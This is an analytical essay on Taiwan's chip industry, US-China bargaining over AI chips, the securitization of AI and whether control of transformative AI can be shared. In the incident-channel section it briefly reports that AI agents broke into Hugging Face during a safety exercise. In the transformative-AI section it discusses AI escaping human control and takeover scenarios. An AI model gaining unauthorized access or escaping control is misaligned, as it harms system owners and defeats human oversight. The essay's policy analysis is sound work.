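In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, in 2022. South Korea had the rest. They forecast that Taiwan would have 47 per cent in 2032 and the United States 28 per cent, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has since added $200 billion to its planned investment in America. Taiwan matters even more for AI, because the leading American chip designers Nvidia and AMD rely on TSMC to make their most advanced AI processors.

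TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in 12 facilities in Arizona, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Some will make chips and others will package them, a process that includes connecting processors to memory. In April 2025, when the planned total was $165 billion, Wei expected Arizona eventually to have about 30 per cent of the company's most advanced capacity, which would still leave most of it in Taiwan.

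The plants in Japan and Germany will do less to replace Taiwan. TSMC has planned 55,000 wafers a month for its first Japanese plant and 40,000 for the German one, together about 7 per cent of the company's total capacity in 2024. Both are designed to make older kinds of chips, mainly for cars, cameras and industry. Konrad Young, a former TSMC research director, estimates in an interview reported by NOWnews that the company may have to pay only 20 to 30 per cent of these projects' cost because local partners and governments provide the rest.

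### The American deal and its reception

In the January deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Washington capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent. The promised investment includes $100 billion that TSMC had already announced in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal*.

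The two governments also describe the deal differently. Washington says Taiwan will provide "at least" another $250 billion in credit guarantees, while Taipei says $250 billion is the maximum. UDN's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看* (2026) reports that the first of five phases has a fund of $1.25 billion.

The two sides signed a fuller trade agreement in February, but later that month the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the tariffs the agreement had reduced. Washington has been rebuilding them under another law. On 25 November it proposed a 15 per cent tariff on Taiwan, with exemptions for chips and servers, and it has until 11 March to announce a decision, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. People News' *美301產能過剩調查台灣列最低級別* (2026) reports that Washington may instead charge 25 per cent on all Taiwanese products if Taiwan's commitments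 prove unsatisfactory.

Chips and related technology make up over 70 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Taiwan has secured favourable treatment under separate chip duties that Washington has not yet announced, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. An existing 25 per cent American chip tariff exempts data centres, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) notes that a pending review could end that exemption.

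President Lai Ching-te called the February agreement a "critical moment" for Taiwan's economy. The opposition was more critical, Wang (2026) reports in *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal*. The Kuomintang worried about food safety and about workers in farming, medicine and the car industry. The smaller Taiwan People's Party complained that the cabinet had not briefed the legislature, where the two parties together hold a majority. The government will submit the agreement for review only once the American rates are final.

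Many Taiwanese call TSMC the "sacred mountain protecting the nation", but they have not treated its factories as a sacred value. The government accepted the company's expansion abroad in return for lower tariffs, and the opposition's first objections were mostly about other industries. But after TSMC's July announcement, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

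Business leaders seem resigned to manufacturing abroad. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) quotes Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the chip-packaging company ASE, as saying of it, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

### What an invader would capture

In earlier wars of conquest, an army that took an oilfield could usually pump the oil. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that a chip plant is different because it depends on foreign suppliers that an invader cannot also seize. It needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, speciality chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. They reason that China would have more to gain from an invasion if TSMC could make its best chips with Taiwanese inputs alone.

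The plants also depend on TSMC's engineers, who could flee or refuse to work. Many of the adjustments that keep a production line running are hard to learn from documents. China's own experienced chip engineers might get some of the older lines working again, but a captured plant would probably be worth much less than the same plant in peacetime.

An invader might gain even if Taiwan's plants stopped producing, because its rivals would lose the chips too. Chinese companies already have limited access to the best AI chips, whereas American companies have built their data centres around them. If Chinese leaders cared mainly about their position relative to the United States, they might see destroying the plants as a benefit. Young raises the possibility that the United States might instead destroy TSMC's plants during an invasion, so that advanced production remained only on American soil.

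### The silicon shield

Taiwan's supporters often describe its chip industry as a "silicon shield". They argue that China depends on Taiwanese chips and so will not attack, and that the rest of the world will defend Taiwan for the same reason.

The first premise is strongest if China expects to keep buying Taiwan's chips. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that trade encourages peace only while leaders expect it to continue, so each new restriction on sales to China weakens this part of the shield. Dependence can also fail to deter when trade is large. It did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Russia later found other buyers for much of its energy. A government that refuses on principle to accept Taiwan's separation may be willing to bear a heavy economic loss if Taiwan declares independence.

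Pham and Scholten think TSMC's supply chain deters China more than trade with Taiwan does. *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the academic study behind their article, compares international crises and concludes that spreading production across many countries generally makes escalation less likely. The evidence on chips is a single case study, and since there has been no war over Taiwan, it cannot show that chips prevented one.

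The second premise is weaker. A country that needs Taiwanese chips has a strong interest in peace, but fighting for Taiwan could destroy the factories that make them. If Beijing promised to keep the chips coming, dependence might become a reason to let China have the island. Young doubts that any country would send troops for chips alone, and notes that Taiwan's location gives its partners other reasons to help. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that the shield could trap the United States.

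The Arizona plants will make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and may weaken its will to defend the island, but they will not help China run captured plants there, because ASML's machines will still come from the Netherlands. Even so, moving production home can unintentionally harm the prospects for peace, according to the study behind Pham and Scholten's article. American officials also see the existing concentration of production in Taiwan as a danger. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in September that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", as reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026).

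### Chips as payment for sovereignty

The United States and Taiwan can bargain over chips and tariffs without settling who owns the island. They signed both of this year's deals through the unofficial offices they use in place of embassies. China and Taiwan could in principle make a similar deal, but it would not change Beijing's claim to the island.

A more ambitious bargain would use chips as a side payment, with China accepting Taiwan's separation in return for a large share of the chips Taiwan makes. Let China be A and Taiwan B in the running example, where A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war. Sovereignty must go to one side, but the two can divide the chips in any proportion. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the value of sovereignty and nine tenths of that of the chip industry.

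If chips make up 20 per cent of the total stake, war is worth 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.40, to China. All the chips are worth only 0.2, so China would not accept them instead of the island. If chips make up 40 per cent of the stake, war is worth about 0.31 to China and the chips are worth 0.4, so a deal becomes possible. Below about a third of the total stake, the chips alone are not enough for a deal, although the parties could add other benefits.

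Chips probably account for less than a third of what China wants from Taiwan. In a survey last winter, far more mainland respondents cited history than semiconductors when explaining why the island mattered.

Even a large enough payment might fail, because people who consider the claim to Taiwan sacred could take it as an insult. This is an inference from other conflicts, mainly from experiments in which offers of money hardened the opposition of Israeli and Palestinian absolutists. If it is right, negotiators would do better to present a chip agreement as ordinary trade, without mentioning what they expect in return.

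### Chips and future power

Advanced chips are also a source of power, because armies use them and companies need them to train AI systems. This creates a commitment problem even though the two sides can divide the chips.

Distrust might prevent a deal in which the United States and Taiwan promised China a steady supply of advanced chips and China promised not to use force, even if each side would otherwise accept the division of output. The chips could help China build stronger weapons and better AI, and it might then demand more. China would also have reason to doubt the deal, since its suppliers could cut it off once it relied on them.

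Denying China the chips carries a different risk, because Chinese leaders who expected to fall permanently behind might prefer to fight before the gap widened. Under Powell's condition for war, however, no shift in the odds of winning would be large enough to cause war if fighting destroyed half the value of the stake. The danger therefore depends on how destructive Chinese leaders expect a war to be and how much they think advanced chips will change the military balance, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

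Taiwan already faces a milder version of the commitment problem with the United States. Its companies reduce American dependence on the island by moving production to Arizona, and they cannot easily reverse the move once the plants are running. In return, Taiwan gets tariff treatment that Washington can change much faster, as the past year has shown. The import quotas give American customers a continuing reason to buy from Taiwan, and Taiwan preserves some leverage by keeping the most advanced technology at home, but neither obliges the United States to defend the island.

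A commitment problem explains the dispute over the chip industry better than indivisibility does. Companies divide the output every day and governments have negotiated quotas for it, but each side struggles to trust the other with the power the chips bring. In the dispute over sovereignty, the refusal to consent still matters more, since Beijing claimed the island even when Taiwan made no advanced chips. If Chinese companies learned to make the most advanced chips, Beijing would have less reason to fear falling behind, but it would still claim the island.

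## The securitization of AI

American and Chinese officials usually treat advanced chips, and the AI systems that companies train on them, as a matter of national security rather than as ordinary goods. In political science, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics. After securitizing an issue, two governments might refuse to bargain over it even though they could easily divide it, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the issue is indivisible.

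### Speakers, audiences and exceptional measures

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional view that security concerns survival but asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of life and death. They thought this could happen in military, environmental, economic, societal or political affairs.

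Suppose a minister declares that foreign AI models endanger the country's power grid. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it. Securitization succeeds if parliament agrees and lets the minister ban the models by decree, without the usual debate.

Securitization theory does not require the threat to be real. It also contains little about the audience, which, as E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* points out, simply accepts or rejects the claim. Most governments answer to several audiences that may disagree. In the United States, Congress can accept that a chip is too dangerous to export while the president sees it as something he can trade.

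### Dangerous or sacred

A government that fears a trade may still make it if the terms leave the country safer. Suppose a batch of chips would earn the seller $10 billion, and its government puts the cost of the added military risk at $6 billion. The government approves the sale, but would refuse if warnings about the buyer raised its estimate to $15 billion. It would agree again if the buyer paid $16 billion, or if inspections at the buyer's data centres cut the estimate to $8 billion. A government that held the chips sacred would refuse all these offers, and the higher price might make it angrier.

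An official who says that national security has no price may still accept a trade that reduces the danger. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles that they had each called essential to their defence.

A stake can be both dangerous and sacred, as nuclear energy seems to have been for some Iranians. American and Chinese leaders have so far defended their AI policies mainly by citing dangers and advantages, and a better offer could in principle address such reasons.

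### Obstacles to a negotiation

Security claims can still keep AI out of ordinary bargaining. They encourage secrecy, which leaves each side guessing about the other's strength. Even a channel for reporting accidents requires a government to admit that its own companies' systems have failed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such a channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. When a stake is sacred, leaders instead use secrecy to hide the talks themselves.

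Security officials may also push aside the people who know how to make deals, though this has not really happened in Washington. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued new chip controls in November 2026 and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a leading negotiator with China. Beijing may instead struggle to find someone who can speak for the whole US government. An economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to" while the Treasury and the Commerce Department quarrel over chips.

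Linking issues also becomes suspect, because an offer of minerals for chips can look like an attempt to gain a military advantage. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the talks themselves, attributing Washington's interest to a fear of losing the AI race and expecting more controls to follow.

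A leader's domestic rivals can call any concession a gift to the enemy. Conceding has probably become politically riskier in Washington since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and a scandal broke over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

### Official language and actual measures

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) applied the theory to official Chinese statements about AI. Zeng argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Historical anxieties about China's technology and the needs of regime security favoured such language. On this account, Beijing wants its audience to contribute to a national effort rather than tolerate emergency powers. Official texts can't show whether the audience believes them, since a local government may repeat the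 language mainly to win funding. In a later book, Zeng argued that economic priorities drive China's AI policies more than security does.

China did take measures after the American chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that the chatbot's success made China anxious about falling behind and about ideological and regime security, and that the government responded by regulating generative AI. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public. The rules protect the Party from unwelcome text and do not limit the agreements China could make with the United States.

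Chinese discussion of military AI is also less triumphant than talk of a race suggests. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) describes considerable admiration for American leadership and a focus on catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it.

Evidence on American discourse is older. In *Mainframes* (2020), Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. A growing number described AI as a competition, but they made up a shrinking share of all articles about AI. The study predates ChatGPT and was not limited to American authors or officials, so it is weak evidence of how American officials discuss AI today.

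In American policy, alarming language and strict measures have often not gone together. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a trained AI system runs on. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Despite this loosening, Trump's officials now call the technology "super intelligence", and Bessent maintains that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

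### Selling restricted chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China on security grounds in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within them. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by American regulators' measure of processing performance. Washington has since bargained over both chips.

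| Date | American measure | What happened in return |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales | China resumes exports of rare-earth magnets; Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales |
| November 2025 | Shelves controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | China shelves sweeping controls on rare earths |
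| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows H200 sales to approved buyers | The government is to receive 25% |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | China threatens countermeasures |

Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the 2025 trade talks. Exchanging it for magnets might count as trading security for security, because missiles and fighter jets need magnets. Taking 15 per cent of Nvidia's sales does not, because the money does not improve security. It would have been strange for officials to accept that money if they had believed that the H20 threatened the country's survival. They also argued that selling the chip served security, because Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to build their own.

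The trade of November 2025 covered more than one product. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's commitments to effectively eliminate its rare-earth controls and stop retaliating against American chip companies. Washington shelved its rule on subsidiaries only weeks after issuing it. Beijing could then bargain for American restraint. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that one Chinese aim at the May 2026 summit was to forestall new export controls, and the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that neither side had announced any.

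These deals are good evidence that securitized chips can remain negotiable, but weaker evidence about the best chips, which Washington held back each time. In January 2026 it also limited H200 shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers, as one would expect for a divisible good. According to CNA, Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. So which chips are banned changes as technology improves. Washington has refused to give up its lead, which is harder to share than a shipment of chips, particularly for anyone who thinks the winner of the AI race will take everything.

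A licence also does not guarantee a sale. In November Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, still the best chip it could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, but Chinese officials also have security concerns. In July 2025, after Washington moved to allow H20 sales again, they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied that any existed, and the officials later discouraged firms from buying the H20.

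The latest rule looks more like securitization as Buzan and colleagues described it. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten national security. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 H200s. The rule took effect on publication, at the start of a 60-day public comment period. American export controls often take effect without prior consultation, though, so the procedure was less exceptional than it looks.

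Even this rule leaves room for bargaining. Officials will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits before travelling to meet Xi in Shenzhen, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." The rule nevertheless took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met.

Congress could make the controls much harder to trade away. A bill introduced in April, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight as background to the November rule. A president can suspend a regulation in return for magnets but cannot repeal a statute. So far the controls have been negotiable under a president who wanted deals and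 had the legal power to make them, but both of those conditions could change.

### What has followed the September dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Officials then discussed AI alongside trade before the leaders met in Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement was part of a package that also included tariff cuts, so neither government insisted on keeping AI separate from trade.

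The United States and China did not need to agree on a name to announce their AI dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House maintained that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two names are a small example of constructive ambiguity, though little depended on the name.

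Triolo explained that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. One trigger could be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. This is a realistic worry, since nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July.

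Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese account is less specific. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

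The Shenzhen understanding seems broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign, and neither side has described a way to verify compliance. Accounts of the summit by CNA and The Straits Times mention no formal session of the dialogue and no working incident channel. The two governments have talked about AI despite framing it as a security issue, but they have not yet accepted a limit that would require either of them to give up much.

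### Whether security language blocks agreement

Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, which he called desecuritization, and many of his successors agree. An overview by Roe, cited in *Securitization (international relations)*, found that theorists tend to see securitization as a negative process that weakens democratic scrutiny. Between states, it can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself frightens the other. Zeng's work on ChatGPT describes such a dilemma between the United States and China. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

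Others would reply that advanced AI is in fact dangerous and that officials would be negligent not to say so. Fear has also produced agreements. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The test ban also shows how fear can limit what a negotiation achieves. The two sides had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but the United States thought it needed inspections on Soviet soil to detect them. It lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would be spies and offered no more than three. They banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and underground testing continued for decades.

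The effect of security language depends on what officials describe as the threat. Describing it as an accident that could hurt both countries, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital, gives them a reason to cooperate, while describing it as the other country's progress lets them justify cutting off its supply of chips. American and Chinese leaders make both claims, often in the same week. An alert channel for accidents resembles the hotline of 1963, because it requires no foreign inspectors. A limit on the AI systems each side may build would be more like the ban on underground nuclear tests, since each government would want to inspect the other's data centres.

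## Whether control over the first transformative AI can be shared

Inspecting data centres would matter most if the systems inside them could decide which country dominates the others. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and on power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Some writers expect the first country to build it to win everything, which would make control over it an indivisible stake. Their argument has four premises:

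1. One country or company will build such a system before anyone else.
2. Its lead will last long enough to be useful.
3. The lead will give it decisive power over its rivals.
4. It cannot share that power.

The central idea is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom coined the term, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes, and used it to mean a technological and general superiority great enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition, under which a state has this advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely.

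*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear even those, and could decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly clearly fits the argument for indivisibility, because rivals that can still retaliate have something to bargain with.

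### Getting there first and staying ahead

The main reason to expect a single winner is that AI can speed up AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI systems could help design better systems and chips, which would then help design the next generation. They think the early stages of this may already be visible in coding agents' work for AI companies.

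AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes and then disputes a common objection that progress will be gradual and spread across many projects. According to this objection, companies and countries will trade and steal technology, several will stay close behind the leader, and coalitions will form against whoever is in front.

Recent experience mostly supports the objection. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, observed that companies' decisions were changing the competitive balance within weeks or months. He expected other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it. Stolen weights can be used the same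 way, and Brundage cites experts at RAND who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

However, later leads may be larger than today's short ones. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems make research ten times as fast. Before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind, but the technological gap has grown tenfold. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

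Production can lag even when research speeds up. Fearon points out in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and that an army must make thousands of decisions before it can use the swarm. A leading state might therefore still have few weapons when its rival caught up, despite having excellent designs.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

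Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might provide such an advantage by locating every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by making a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

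Fearon thinks neither is likely. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, with 7 per cent of America's population, can deter an American invasion. To remove that threat, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously, in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or move its submarines into a lake. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds.

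His argument is strongest against the idea that a leader could conquer another nuclear power. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory or improve China's chances in an attack on Taiwan. The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a monopoly need not lead to domination. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb. However, the American arsenal was small then, and a strategic monopoly through AI would by definition be more complete.

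Governments might also act on a mistaken belief that AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could easily disagree about who is stronger.

### What governments could divide

Control over a powerful AI system consists of several powers and benefits, and governments could divide most of them.

| Part of control | A way to divide it | Main weakness |
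|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fixed shares or yearly payments | The payer may stop when it no longer fears the recipient |
| Access | Equal use, or release to others after a set delay | The owner can cut it off |
| Computing power | Quotas of chips, with data centres in several countries | A country can hide chips or seize them |
| Votes | Weighted votes, or a veto for each side | The country that hosts the system can ignore the result |
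| Inspection rights | Agreed sites and numbers of visits | Inspectors may learn valuable secrets |
| Timing | Pauses, staged releases and expiry dates | A secret project can continue during a pause |

Temporary agreements can be particularly useful when nobody knows what AI will be able to do. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. A government that would never give up influence permanently might give it up for five years, but a temporary agreement helps little if the balance of power changes permanently in the meantime.

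Final command, the power to stop the system or override its other orders, is harder to share, but two governments can still give each other a veto. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American nuclear missiles that neither country could fire alone, because a British and an American officer each held a key. That arrangement was between allies, and it suited missiles because a disagreement would leave them unfired, which was the safe outcome. An AI system that defends a computer network has to act constantly, so a deadlock over its orders could be disastrous for both owners.

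Two governments that want opposite things may also be able to divide the choice of the system's goals by limiting where each one's wishes apply, though one system cannot fully serve both. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that defines how an AI model should behave. Each government could then use AI for its own purposes at home, but not to overpower the other. This would divide the system's goals by territory, so it would work least well where the territory is in dispute. In Taiwan's case, the system would first need to determine whose sovereignty to respect, which Beijing and Taipei have disputed since 1949.

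*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, calls for research into formal rules for sharing control of powerful systems, partly to prevent wars over how to use them. It describes a hypothetical AI assistant, Medi, that proposes joint plans to two people, Alice and Bob. If Medi's plans do not appeal to Bob, he may walk away even if an outsider would call them fair, and states may do the same.

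### An example of a shift in power

Even a perfectly divisible stake would not guarantee peace. Suppose A and B are equally strong and share a stake equally, and war would destroy a fifth of its value. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year to each, so both prefer to keep their halves. But A is about to complete an AI system that will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 for good. War will then be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A, which leaves at most 0.36 for B. B does better to fight now. Powell's condition for war gives the same answer:

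Δ(1 − d) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than d = 0.2.

A smaller shift need not cause a war. If AI raised A's chance of winning only to 0.74, B could keep up to about 0.41 and would not need to fight unless A demanded more.

Doubt about AI can also keep the peace. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one and whether it would use it. Suppose B expects to be left with 0.36 if all three are true and to keep its half otherwise. B will wait as long as it thinks the chance that all three are true is below about 71 per cent. If B thinks each is 80 per cent likely, independently of the others, that chance is only 51 per cent, so B waits.

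The destructiveness of war matters even more. If war would destroy over a third of the stake's value, B would not fight even if AI were certain to give A victory, because A would still have to leave B a large share to make peace better than a costly war. But a strategic monopoly would let A win without suffering damage and take everything. B would then prefer to fight now even if that destroyed four fifths of the value, since an even chance of keeping the remaining fifth is worth a tenth of the original stake and waiting is worth nothing. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI could free its owner from the fear of retaliation, which Fearon doubts.

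Governments have considered preventive attacks on new technologies before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to stop another state from gaining a monopoly. This fits the model, because a leader also loses relative power when a rival catches up.

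### Joint projects

A joint project could prevent the shift in power. If A and B owned the same system and could use it equally, their odds in a war might stay even.

The closest historical precedent is a failed attempt to share control of atomic technology. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and would not give up its veto over punishments for violators. The governments disagreed mainly about who would take the first risk, not about whether control could be shared. But the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, so it might have rejected better terms too.

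A joint AI project would face the same difficulty over the order of steps. Before it produced anything, each country would have to hand over chips and research that could help the other. Engineers could split the key to the model's encrypted weights so that neither country could decrypt them alone, but the machines running the model have to decrypt them, and the host country might copy them then. Scientists would also take home what they learned, and either government could use it in a secret project.

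### Shared benefits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Under it, an AI company would promise to give away a large part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. A company that is unlikely to make such profits loses little by promising now, and a court could enforce the promise later.

Sharing profits is a sensible way to spread wealth, but it does less to make rival states secure. A court can enforce a contract against a company only while the government supports the court, and a government with a decisive advantage could take over the company or forbid the payments. Even if the payments continued, the military balance would be as uneven as before.

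In the example, B would not fight if A could guarantee it 0.4 a year. A would keep 0.6 but could expect 0.64 from war once its system was ready, so it would gain 0.04 by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could remove such a temptation by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. The host would seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its word. Chips worth more than 0.04 a year to A would be enough. But if A could take everything without a fight, the chips would have to be worth more than 0.4, or two fifths of the whole stake. A state that powerful might also be able to take its chips back by force.

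Money is a particularly weak guarantee, because a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Access to the technology is more useful to a rival that fears falling behind, as long as the owner cannot switch it off.

### Mutual limits

Governments could also agree not to build the most dangerous systems, or use threats to deter each other from building them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The sabotage could range from hidden cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way, and recommend building data centres away from cities and making them more transparent.

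A state would lose much less by sabotaging a rival's AI project than by going to war, so a threat of sabotage is easier to believe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see some promise in deterrence but expect it to slow AI development without stopping it permanently. They also warn that if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

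Fear of losing control of AI gives both sides another reason to accept limits. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI system that escaped human control could dominate both the country that built it and that country's rivals. Nobody would win the prize in that case, so a race would be less attractive even to the likely winner. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds in a series of game models that such shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. These risks encourage cooperation only if leaders believe in them, because a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control would worry only about coming second.

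### Would abundance make sharing easy?

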